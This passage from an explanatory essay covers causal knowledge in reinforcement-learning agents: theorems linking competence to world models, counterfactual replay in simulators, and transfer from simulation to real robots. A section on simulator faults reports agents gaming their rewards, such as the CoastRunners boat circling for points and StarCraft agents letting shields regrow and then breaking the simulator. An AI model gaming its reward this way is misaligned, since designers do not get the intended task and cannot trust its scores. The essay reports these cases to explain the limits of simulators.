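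The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from each network's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor indicated whether they were. After the agent had entered one arm and come back, accuracy was 97% to 100% for the networks with memory and still 50% for the one without. In effect, the agents with memory had tried a control and retained the result.

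A second theorem is about recovering a model from memory. If a memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve certain probe goals, it also contains enough to reconstruct the approximate effects of actions in the current state. This is not very surprising, because the value of a probe goal is by definition a prediction about the next state. In the grid, a decoder that used one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

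### From competence in a simulator to causal knowledge

These theorems have the form "if an agent is this competent, it has this much of a model". Training in one simulator doesn't necessarily produce the competence they assume. A driving agent that has learned to reach one destination without collisions has shown that it can achieve one goal in one environment, so none of the theorems implies that it has a general model of how its brakes work. Most such agents can't accept a goal like "succeed at most six times in ten", so an analyst couldn't use the betting method on them.

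Training on many goals, or in many versions of a simulator, comes closer to meeting the assumptions. But the 2024 theorem requires robustness to changes in every variable that matters, which nobody could test exhaustively in a realistic environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have correspondingly less causal knowledge. This weaker claim seems more useful in practice, although they don't prove it. Under either claim, the agent's model is of the environment in which it is competent, so tests run only in a simulator can only show that it has a model of the simulator.

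It is also debatable how much the betting results add to their assumptions, since an agent that bets correctly for every $k$ has nearly stated the probability outright. Richens and colleagues regard the goals as simple either-or tasks and think other sets of simple goals would also work. Nayebi states that goals can only force an agent to make the distinctions they test. The inference is most persuasive for tasks that people set in practice. Richens and colleagues describe a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well across many machines and buildings, the robot would need a good idea of its chances with each option, but a few such choices would constrain its probabilities only loosely.

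Richens and colleagues note that an agent can also succeed at many goals in a fixed environment without knowing how variables within the same state affect one another. For example, the earlier robot with the button, the lamp and the door can meet the 2025 theorem's standard without knowing whether the light opens the door. That knowledge would matter if the bulb burnt out, but this would be a change in the environment, and only the 2024 theorem covers such changes. If the robot could unscrew the bulb itself, however, some goals would require it to know what the button does without the lamp. The amount of causal knowledge the 2025 theorem implies therefore depends on what the agent can do.

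Finally, an agent may not use the model that an analyst can extract from it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. Suppose a robot's designer worked out the correct first move for every bet and stored the moves in a table, along with instructions for carrying out the ten tries. An analyst could infer the 70% from the robot's choices, even though the designer did the predicting and the robot only looks up moves. The theorems apply to this robot as much as to one that learned by trial and error, so the proof does not justify the word "learn" in the title of the 2024 paper.

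Training is unlikely to produce a large table of this kind, because an agent that handles many goals benefits from reusing what it has learned. But this argument is about how networks learn and isn't part of any of the proofs. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to alter its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes to match, or give it problems that stored answers wouldn't cover.

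## Whether replaying an episode in a simulator answers hindsight questions

A programmer can save a simulated episode at any moment and later rerun it from that point with the same random numbers and a different action. Nobody can do this in the real world, which is why hindsight counterfactuals failed Raghavan and Bareinboim's test for what an experimenter can measure. Their once-only rule does not hold for a program, so replay seems to let an experimenter measure these counterfactuals.

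Replaying an episode gives a definite answer about the simulator program, but programs with identical transition probabilities can give different answers. The usual ways of checking a simulator against data do not show which answer is right for the target system.

### Infer, change, recompute

As in Yu and Inamura's procedure, answering a hindsight counterfactual takes three steps: infer the exogenous noise, change the action and recompute the outcome. Many values of the noise are usually compatible with what happened, so the answer is usually a probability. Replay makes the inference unnecessary because the simulator drew the noise itself, and restoring its random-number generator to the saved state reproduces the same draws.

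The simplest case is a board game against a program that always makes the same reply in the same position. Suppose an agent loses after playing in one corner, and we want to know what would have happened if it had played in another. Someone who knew the rules and the opponent's program could have worked out the answer before the game, and seeing the loss doesn't change it. There is no noise to infer from the episode, so the what-if query and the hindsight counterfactual have the same answer.

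When the rules are deterministic, the hindsight answer is sure to match the what-if answer only if the whole state is visible. In a card game, nothing random happens after the deal, but a player who can't see the other hands learns something about them from how the round went, so the two answers can differ.

### Three programs with the same probabilities

Suppose action $a$ succeeds with probability 0.6 and action $b$ with probability 0.5. An agent chose $b$ and failed. Would $a$ have succeeded? Three programmers could each write a simulator to this specification:

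- Shared draw: the program draws one number $u$ between 0 and 1. Action $a$ succeeds if $u$ is below 0.6, and $b$ succeeds if $u$ is below 0.5.
- Separate draws: the thresholds are the same, but each action has its own random number.
- Opposed: the program draws one number $u$. Action $a$ succeeds if $u$ is below 0.6, and $b$ succeeds if $u$ is 0.5 or above.

With the shared draw, $b$'s failure means that $u$ was at least 0.5. Action $a$ would have succeeded only if $u$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a fifth of the remaining range, so the answer is 0.2. With separate draws, $b$'s failure gives no information about $a$'s number, so the answer is 0.6. In the opposed program, the failure means that $u$ was below 0.5, so $a$ would certainly have succeeded.

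| | Shared draw | Separate draws | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions would succeed | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Only $a$ would succeed | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Only $b$ would succeed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Neither would succeed | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| **Chance that $a$ would have succeeded, if $b$ failed** | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| **Chance that $a$ would have succeeded, if $b$ succeeded** | 100% | 60% | 20% |

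An agent could train in all three programs without finding any difference, because each episode shows the result of only one action. The programs differ in their coupling, meaning how the outcomes of different actions are related in the same case. The earlier coin example has the same structure with even odds. Under Tian and Pearl's limits, experiments with these success rates are consistent with any answer from 0.2 to 1, and the shared and opposed programs give the two extremes. A programmer could get any value in between by randomly choosing which of the two rules to use in each episode.

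Each replay gives the correct answer for its own program, and each program meets the specification. A programmer who uses the shared draw because it takes the least code also decides, perhaps without noticing, that $a$ never fails where $b$ would have succeeded.

Knowledge of the target system can justify one of the couplings. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two ways of throwing a ball and $u$ is the strength of the wind. If strong wind spoils both throws, the shared draw is a reasonable model. If the wind blows from either side and each throw suits one direction, the opposed program is a closer model. As with the coin, an engineer could find out which case holds by measuring the wind before each throw.

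### The same seed does not guarantee the same noise

A simulator may not implement the coupling its programmer chose. A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the program usually takes them in order. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, point out that an action can change how many numbers the program uses, so that every later event receives a different number than it did in the original episode.

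In one example, a program simulates an epidemic and uses its first random number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, it uses the second to set the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, there is no incubation time to set, so the program uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and stay healthy in the other, although the vaccine had no effect on that person's risk. Even a placebo can change who falls ill if the program uses an extra random number to check whether it worked.

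According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), most agent-based epidemic simulators draw all their random numbers from a single generator, and paired runs lose their correlation soon after they first differ. A replayed robot episode could have the same problem. If the simulator draws a random number for each contact with the floor and the new action leads to one more contact, all the later gusts and slips will be different, almost as if the two runs had not started with the same noise.

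Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that extra events elsewhere do not change it. Someone still has to write the labels, and their choice affects the replay. Suppose a patient has an examination at a fixed time, with one nurse in the original run and a different nurse in the replay. If the label names the appointment, the replay uses the same random number as the original run, but if it names the patient and the nurse, the replay uses a new one. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling decision that no software can make automatically, because it requires deciding what counts as the same event in two different histories.

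An ordinary simulation is still valid. Each run follows the right probabilities, so averages over many runs of one scenario are correct. This problem affects only statements about what would have happened in a particular run.

### Why learning can do without the right coupling

An agent that is choosing between $a$ and $b$ for the future needs their average difference. If $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ are the outcomes in the same case, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

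$$E[Y_a - Y_b] = E[Y_a] - E[Y_b] = 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1,$$

however the outcomes go together. The table shows the same thing: the share of cases in which only $a$ would succeed, minus the share in which only $b$ would, is 10 percentage points in every column.

The coupling does affect how many replays it takes to measure that difference. The variance of the difference in a single pair of runs is

$$\text{Var}(Y_a - Y_b) = \text{Var}(Y_a) + \text{Var}(Y_b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_a, Y_b),$$

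where the covariance is positive if the two outcomes tend to succeed and fail together. It comes to 0.09 with the shared draw, 0.49 with separate draws and 0.89 in the opposed program. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.05, an engineer would need 36 pairs of runs in the shared program, 196 with separate draws and 356 in the opposed one. Reusing random numbers can therefore make matters worse. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays the decisions of language agents, recommends measuring the covariance on trial data before choosing how to share them.

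Using the same random draws in the original run and the replay usually helps a great deal when the environment is noisy and one action makes little difference. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a simulator in which eight agents, representing hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a randomly spreading fire. If all eight receive the same team reward, it doesn't show how much each agent's action contributed. The simulator replays each step without one agent's water or firebreak, using the same random draw for the spread of the fire, and rewards that agent for the burning its action prevented.

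Over eight training runs for each method, this reduced the burn score, a measure of how much of the map burned and for how long, from 26.6% with the team reward to 20.9%. In a separate test on 32 saved moments, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger when the two replays used independent random draws than when they shared them. With independent draws, 46.9% of the individual rewards were negative, meaning that the firefighting appeared to have increased burning. With shared draws none were negative, because in this simulator an agent's water or firebreak never increases burning if the draw is the same. The choice between shared and independent draws therefore affects whether a given water drop appears harmful in hindsight, but not the average benefit of water drops.

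Moghaddasi also used replay to check the estimates that agents learn. Four trained networks accounted for over 90% of the variation in the team's results, but they assigned individual actions 9 to 42 times as much credit as replay measured. For one network, though, even 256 replays of each action to the end of the episode were too few to rank the actions reliably.

*CounterPlay* (2026) restores a simulated traffic scene and has a driving policy try it again in a more cautious or aggressive style, using the same random draws so that differences in the result reflect the style. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies replay to agents that write software, and deliberately corrupts it by resampling the output of some steps. Performance fell gradually, and averaging two replays instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Averaging helps when imperfect replay only adds noise,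 but it can't correct the error if the replay restores the wrong state.

### Noise that is a hidden fact

Outside a simulator there is no saved random number generator, so anyone who wants to replay a recorded episode has to infer the noise. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to show that this could help an agent learn a difficult task. Its method, counterfactually-guided policy search, infers the circumstances behind each recorded episode and trains the agent on what would have happened in those circumstances if it had acted differently.

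Buesing and colleagues tested their method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. In their version the agent sees very little, because at every step each tile has a 90% chance of appearing empty whatever is on it. Moves are deterministic and they gave the method the true rules, so the main unknown was the starting layout, or level.

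An ordinary model-based method, which learns to generate new levels and practises on those, worked badly because the generator often produced unsolvable levels, and estimates of a policy's performance were far off. Levels inferred from full recordings of 50 steps were reliable, and the estimates became more accurate as the recordings got longer. A standard method that reweights recorded results failed, with errors above 80%, because the recordings came from an agent that moved at random. In training, the counterfactual method, which uses the full recordings, also beat the versions that invented levels or inferred them from the first observation alone.

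Buesing and colleagues wanted these replays to produce a better average. They prove that averaging hindsight answers over all the episodes that might have occurred gives the ordinary effect of the intervention. In the three programs, action $b$ fails half the time, so the two hindsight answers have equal weight and their average is 60% in every column (20% and 100%, 60% and 60%, or 100% and 20%).

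The coupling in Sokoban comes from assuming that the level is the same whatever the agent does and that the known rules determine the rest. This assumption is unusually secure because the level existed before the agent moved, and anyone with access to the full state could look at it. Buesing and colleagues relied on that access. They trained their level-inference network on examples where the true level was available, so their hindsight answers were tested against data. They warn that poor inference could lead to blaming an agent's action for a result that was due to its circumstances, which would make the alternatives look too good.

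### Choosing a coupling on principle

When transitions are random, there may be no level to look up. Oberst and Sontag (2019) study this case in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, using hospital treatment as their example. They show that the ambiguity in the three programs also arises with more than two outcomes, and that some couplings give very odd answers.

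Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the patient had outcome 2 after the actual treatment.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the actual treatment | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability with the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A program could divide the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals, one per outcome, and see where a single random number falls. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative treatment would have led to outcome 3, and if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to outcome 4. The order doesn't affect the probabilities. But outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and doesn't change the chance of outcome 2.

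Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the actual outcome was $i$, the alternative could have produced $j$ instead only if it multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the example, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the patient would have had either outcome 2 again or outcome 4.

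They then give a model that satisfies the condition, based on a known way of drawing random outcomes called the Gumbel-max trick. Each possible outcome $j$ receives its own random bonus $g_j$, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the highest value of

$$\log p_j + g_j,$$

where $p_j$ is its probability. To answer a hindsight question, an analyst draws bonuses that are compatible with the actual outcome, keeps them fixed, and replaces the probabilities with those for the other action. When there are only two outcomes, stability amounts to the earlier "no harm" assumption, applied to the action with the higher success rate. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives 0.2 in the example with $a$ and $b$, like the shared draw.

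The principle is reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag say that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data". The opposed program violates stability but produces the same records. A doctor might have reason to believe that two drugs suit different patients, in which case the opposed program would be the better model.

Their experiment shows that hindsight answers can be useful even when they are wrong. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hid two variables from the learner: blood glucose and whether the patient had diabetes. Standard methods rated the learned treatment policy above the simulated doctors' policy, although it was much worse. The Gumbel-max replays were just as optimistic on average, but they also picked out individual patients, including a tenth of the total who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the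 new policy. These hindsight claims were false, but they were specific enough for a doctor to check against the chart. The full record of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

A more cautious approach is to report every answer that the transition probabilities allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, criticise the habit of choosing a single causal model, usually the Gumbel-max model. They treat each value of the noise as a rule that gives a next state for every combination of state and action. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has $10^{40}$ such rules, and a causal model assigns a probability to each. Many assignments fit the same transition probabilities, and the aim is to find the highest and lowest hindsight answers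 they give.

Without further assumptions the range is often too wide to be useful, and *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem compounds over several steps. If $b$ failed three times in a row, with fresh noise each time, the chance that $a$ would have succeeded all three times could be anything from 0.8% to 100%. The paper therefore assumes counterfactual stability, and also that seeing an outcome never makes that outcome less likely under the alternative action. The second assumption also excludes the opposed program. The paper's method then searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good result under every remaining causal model, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities. This accounts for more uncertainty than relying on a single model does, but the data still do not test the assumptions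 that narrow the range.

### Separating the action from luck

*Look Back* avoids the problem by using hindsight only to improve an average. Its learning rule compares the return from an agent's action with the average return from several alternatives, and makes the action more likely if it did better. An existing method draws fresh noise for each alternative, so a good action can look bad because of an unlucky draw. *Look Back* reuses the noise from the recorded episode, which cancels out much of the luck in the comparison.

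In one experiment in *Look Back*, the agent sees a number from -10 to 10 and has to pick a matching one, but random noise shifts its choice. Suppose the target is 3, the agent picks 5, and the result is 4. If the noise adds to the choice, it must have been -1, so picking 4 would have hit the target. In hindsight 4 was the best choice, but 3 is still the best policy because the next noise will be different and the noise averages zero. A learner that copied the best choice in hindsight each time would be fitting its choices to random noise. *Look Back* applies the same noise to the action and its alternatives and averages over many episodes, which leads the agent towards 3.

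The data don't establish whether the noise is added to every choice. The noise is symmetric around zero, so an environment that added it to odd choices and subtracted it from even ones would produce each result just as often. In that environment, picking 4 would have given 5 and missed. The paper proves that this ambiguity doesn't bias the learning, because the average update is the same with exact counterfactuals from any causal model that fits the transition probabilities. Only the variance of the update depends on the model.

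The proof guarantees that reusing noise gives lower variance than drawing fresh noise only when the variation due to luck is large enough compared with the variation due to the interaction between noise and action. Luck means variation in the return that would occur whatever the agent did, and interaction means variation in how much better one action is than another. With four runs per comparison, the standard deviation due to luck has to be at least about 3.8 times that due to the interaction. In the number game, the method learned faster and more steadily than competing methods as the noise increased.

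The paper also distinguishes visible noise, which an observer can work out from the recorded transition, from hidden noise, such as the result of "a gamble that was not played". A game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds has mostly visible noise, because the obstacles appear on the screen. The researchers trained a world model that turns random noise into the next image. They ran it backwards to find the noise behind a recorded image, then forwards with that noise and a different action. The obstacles in the new images differed from the recorded ones about a quarter as much as obstacles generated from fresh noise did.

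Agents trained on these replays hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with fresh noise from the model. When the replays came from the real game, the rates were 3.3% and 7.3%. Results with fresh noise varied widely across the 15 training runs, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the difference, though the steadier training with replays is also an advantage.

In the dinosaur game, the coupling depends on how the network happened to learn to turn noise into images. It is sensible for the replay to keep the same obstacles, and the recording directly supports this for a cactus that was already on the screen before the jump. For a cactus that appears later, the recordings can show that jumping doesn't change how often cacti appear, but they can't show that this particular cactus would have appeared anyway. Checking the game's code could answer that question,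 but the learning method works without the answer.

### When a decision depends on the coupling

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a system that answers hindsight questions so that a robot can tell a bad choice from bad luck. If a robot arm pushes a red block into a blue one, the system infers masses, friction and any momentary disturbance from the way the blocks move. To work out what would have happened if the arm had grasped the red block instead, it keeps these fixed and replaces the chain of contacts, so the gripper holds the red block and the collision disappears. It then adds the calculated difference between the two actions' outcomes to the outcome that actually occurred. Objects that neither action would touch stay exactly where the recording shows them.

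Yang and colleagues prove that recorded outcomes do not determine the coupling, using two models much like those in the coin example. In the first, both actions lead to the outcome $U$, where $U$ is noise centred on zero. In the second, one action leads to $U$ and the other to $-U$.

The system fixes the coupling by assuming that every action takes place in the same physical situation and differs only in the contacts it creates. Training enforces this with a round trip: the system predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. This is a useful consistency check, but both models in the paper's own proof would pass it. Under the model with $U$ and $-U$, a system given $-U$ can infer $U$ and recover the original outcome exactly. The coupling therefore depends on the physical assumptions, not on the round trip.

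Some of those assumptions can be tested. A block's mass stays the same between attempts, so another push can show whether the robot inferred it correctly. A momentary slip of the gripper doesn't recur, so no later push can show how that slip would have affected a different action.

This matters more for *WhatIf* than for *Look Back*, because the proposed planner uses the coupling to choose actions. It rejects a new plan that would too often do worse than the old one in the same situation, even if the new plan is better on average. In the example with $a$ and $b$, switching from $b$ to $a$ does harm whenever only $b$ would have succeeded. This never happens with the shared draw, but it happens in 20% of cases with separate draws and in 40% in the opposed program. A planner that allows harm in at most 10% of cases would therefore switch in the shared program and refuse in the other two, although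 the average gain is the same in all three and the planner could not tell from any record of past attempts which program it was in.

Yang and colleagues describe experiments but report no results. They plan to copy a simulated scene, try another action with the same random seed, and compare the outcome with their system's prediction. Accurate predictions would show that the system had learned the simulator's coupling, provided that the same seed supplied the same noise to the same events. A real robot's slips and disturbances would follow that coupling only if the simulator's programmer had chosen it for physical reasons.

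## Whether what is learned in a simulator holds in the world

A robot that has pushed thousands of boxes in a simulator has learned, at best, how often a push succeeds in that program. To conclude anything about a real warehouse, its engineers need a further premise about how the warehouse resembles the program. The two need to be alike only in whatever affects the outcome of a push, apart from differences that someone can measure and correct for.

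Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out what we must assume about two settings to carry a causal finding from one to the other. Their examples are mostly medical, such as a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. They call an effect transportable if an analyst can calculate it for the new place from experiments in the old place and observational data from the new one. The theory also applies to simulators, which they don't discuss, if we treat the simulator as the old place and the target system as the new one.

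### Correcting for a measured difference

Suppose a push succeeds with probability 0.9 on dry floors and 0.3 on wet ones, both in the simulator and in the warehouse. In the simulator 90% of floors are dry, and the agent can't tell which. Its estimate of the success rate will approach

$$0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.3 = 0.84.$$

In the warehouse only half the floors are dry, so the rate there is

$$0.5 \cdot 0.9 + 0.5 \cdot 0.3 = 0.60.$$

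The agent's estimate is causal and accurate for the simulator, but it can still lead to the wrong choice in the world. Suppose lifting a box works 70% of the time on any floor, while pushing works more often than that in the simulator but less often in the warehouse. An agent that relies on its simulator estimates will push boxes in the warehouse, even though lifting works better there.

An engineer can correct the estimate without a single real push, by surveying the warehouse floors and averaging the simulator's two success rates in the new proportions. In general form, this is Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula:

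$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\, P^*(z),$$

where the star marks probabilities in the target system and $z$ is the state of the floor. The first factor comes from simulated trials and the second from the survey. A robot with a moisture sensor wouldn't even need the survey to choose well. It would learn to push on dry floors and lift on wet ones, which is the best policy in both places, although it would succeed 88% of the time in the simulator and 80% in the warehouse.

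Pearl and Bareinboim express the premise with a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, in which an extra node points to each variable that might be determined differently in the two places. In the floor example, an extra node points to the state of the floor, but none points to the outcome of the push because we assume that, given the action and the state of the floor, a push works the same way in both places. The formula is valid if, once we have set the action and know $z$, the extra nodes give no further information about the outcome. Simulated trials contain no information about the warehouse, so they can't show where the extra nodes belong.

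Choosing the wrong $z$ can make the estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of researchers who reweight a trial by language skills, when people's response actually depends on age and the relationship between age and language skills differs between the two cities. In the robot's case, the wrong $z$ might be the floor's shine. Suppose every wet floor in the simulator shines and no dry floor does, while the warehouse has polished floors that shine whether wet or dry. Reweighting by shine then predicts that 30% of pushes will succeed, half the true rate and further off than the uncorrected 84%.

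The difference may also lie in a step between the action and the outcome. Real motors may produce less force for a given command than simulated ones do, even if the same force moves a box equally well in both places. An engineer can then measure the force that real motors produce for each command and rely on the simulator for how that force moves the box. A similar approach worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. According to He and Xu's survey of 232 works, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the simulator's motor equations with a learned network in 2019. Policies trained in the improved simulator worked on the real robot without further training, and the robot could get up after a fall.

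Reweighting cannot supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If dust makes real floors slippery and the simulator has no dust, it gives no success rate for dusty floors to put into the formula. In the causal diagram, an extra node then points directly at the outcome of the push, and nothing the engineer can measure in both the simulator and the world accounts for the difference. This is the formal counterpart of Roush's argument about unknown mechanisms.

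### Agents that exploit faults in the simulator

A simulator can be accurate almost everywhere and still teach an agent something useless, because the agent learns to do whatever earns the most reward in the simulator. Imagine a simulator with 100 ways to push a box. It models 99 of them correctly, and the best of these succeeds 80% of the time. A fault in the contact equations gives the last one a success rate of 95% when the true rate is 5%. The average error is less than one percentage point, but a well-trained agent will choose the faulty push, and more training only makes this more likely.

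Early work with evolutionary algorithms, which vary designs at random and keep the best, produced behaviour that relied on errors in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated ordinary movements accurately enough. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so fast that the calculation went wrong and propelled them through the water. Another simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a rule of thumb allowed it. A creature's lowest cells could then sink into the ground between two steps, and the program corrected this by pushing them upwards, which gave the creature an extra boost.

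*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, also mentions reinforcement learning agents that learned to "surf" on boxes in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. An agent standing on a box could grab it and move both of them, which let it ride over the walls of a shelter.

These agents learned causal knowledge by every test so far. Twitching causes speed in Sims's program, and a randomised trial inside the program would confirm it, but the same relationship doesn't hold in real water.

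A faulty reward can cause problems that a more accurate simulator would not fix. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The agent had correctly learned how to score points, but its designers had wrongly assumed that a high score meant winning the race. Removing one exploit can lead to another. Dharna and colleagues describe teams of agents in StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemies, and let the enemies' shields grow back so that they could damage them again. After a patch closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

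An exploit shows engineers where their simulator is faulty, provided they recognise it. A simulated creature that twitches its way across a pool is clearly exploiting a fault, but a gait that relies on slightly more grip than real rubber provides looks sensible on the screen, and the engineers may only discover the problem when the robot falls over.

### Training across many simulators

Engineers usually address differences between the simulator and the world with domain randomisation. They train the agent in many versions of the simulator, with different friction, masses, delays, lighting or camera positions. A trick that depends on one exact setting then earns little reward, and engineers hope that real conditions will fall within the range covered in training.

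Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, popularised the approach with a network that located objects on a table. They trained it on crude simulated images, without trying to make them realistic, and randomised the colours, patterns, lights, camera positions and stray objects. On 480 real webcam images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. Its error on simulated images was smaller, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm. The network learned only to locate objects, so the result doesn't test whether what is learned in simulation about the effects of actions holds in the world.

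How well the agent can act depends on whether it can tell which version of the simulator it is in. A policy with memory can find this out from its first few steps and adjust, as in the earlier grid with swapped controls. Without memory, the policy has to compromise between slippery and sticky floors.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The training procedure, called automatic domain randomisation, widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. They found signs that the policy's memory adapted to the particular hand and cube.

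Randomising a simulator's settings doesn't add mechanisms that the simulator lacks. When the project's researchers sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the joints moved visibly differently. In the simulator, the two outer joints of a finger bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand one bent before the other. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, then tuned the joint settings to match the recordings, and performance improved significantly. Jie Tan and colleagues had a similar experience with a four-legged robot in 2018, according to He and Xu, who report that randomisation worked only after the team had improved the model of the motors.

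### How well robots transfer now

Engineers still randomise the conditions in simulators when training robots. *ADEPT* (2026), a system for dexterous manipulation, varies the stiffness of a robot's joints from half to twice the default and widens the ranges of its randomised conditions as the success rate rises. Ordinary randomisation uses one set of conditions per episode. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to catch objects by simulating about ten sets at once, so the agent had to choose an action that allowed for several possible outcomes. The resulting policies worked on the real robot without further training.

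*DexSim2Real* (2026) reports success rates in simulation and on a real robot for three ways of randomising the simulation. The third uses a large pretrained model to tune the randomisation, partly by judging how realistic the simulation looks.

| Training | Pick and place, simulated | Pick and place, real | Stacking, simulated | Stacking, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 58.3% |
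| Automatic randomisation | 94.1% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 65.1% |
| Tuned by a pretrained model | 96.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |

The simulated results predict the real ones poorly. In pick and place, all three methods are within four percentage points of one another in the simulator but differ by up to 21 points on the robot. In stacking, plain randomisation does better than automatic randomisation in the simulator but worse in reality. The third system also has additional sensing, so its lead may not be due to randomisation alone.

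*VLK* (2026) found that a humanoid robot's success rate at walking fell from 90% to 41% when it was trained without visual randomisation, and that varying the lighting alone restored it to 87%. But the robot was tested in a simulator that also varied the lighting and camera positions. The result shows that training with such variation helps the robot handle it in simulation, which is weaker evidence about how the robot would perform in a real room.

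Simulated data can now work about as well as real data on some tasks. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot had to walk to objects and handle them. After training on 100 simulated examples, it completed 43.3% of real-world tasks, about as many as after training on 100 real demonstrations. The researchers then changed the robot's starting point, the position of the table, and the objects and goals. Under these new conditions, a version trained on 800 simulated examples succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the version trained on 100 real demonstrations. This second comparison was unequal because the simulated examples were more numerous and covered more situations, though simulators are well suited to producing that variety.

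Skills learned in simulation are harder to transfer when they involve contact with soft materials. He and Xu describe a cloth-handling robot from 2018 trained with randomised images and physics. In the real world, it succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. They conclude that the robot learned to see the cloth and make the broad movements but did not learn how the material behaves, and that increasing the randomisation has done least to close the gap. This is what we would expect from the theory if simulators get the mechanism of cloth wrong rather than its settings.

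Overall, the evidence is weaker than the number of successful robots suggests. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer, one per paper, including claims about transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 of the papers, the comparison isolated what was supposed to transfer. Only 15 also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them.

### World models fitted to records

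A learned world model reproduces any confounding in the data it is fitted to, even when the data come from the target system. Suppose human operators in the warehouse push boxes on dry floors and lift them on wet ones, and their log includes the actions and results but not the floor conditions. A model fitted to this log will predict that 90% of pushes succeed, because every recorded push was on a dry floor. An agent that practises in the model will learn to always push and will succeed 60% of the time in the warehouse, whereas lifting would succeed 70% of the time. The transport formula can't correct this, because the log doesn't show which floors were wet.

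Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states three conditions under which a predictor fitted to recorded behaviour is also a model of interventions:

- Consistency: the recorded result of an action is what setting that action from outside would have produced.
- Exchangeability: given what the model can observe, no confounding remains.
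- Positivity, as for online agents: no action is missing from the records in any situation.

The warehouse log violates the second condition. Like Bareinboim and colleagues, Yu proves that such records can fail to determine the effect of an action. In Yu's small example, a demonstrator sees a coin that reads 0 or 1 and always chooses the action with the same number, but the records omit the coin. In one environment the outcome copies the action, and in another it copies the coin. Both environments produce the same records, because the action, coin and outcome always agree. But if someone sets the action to 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment and is 1 only half the time in the second.

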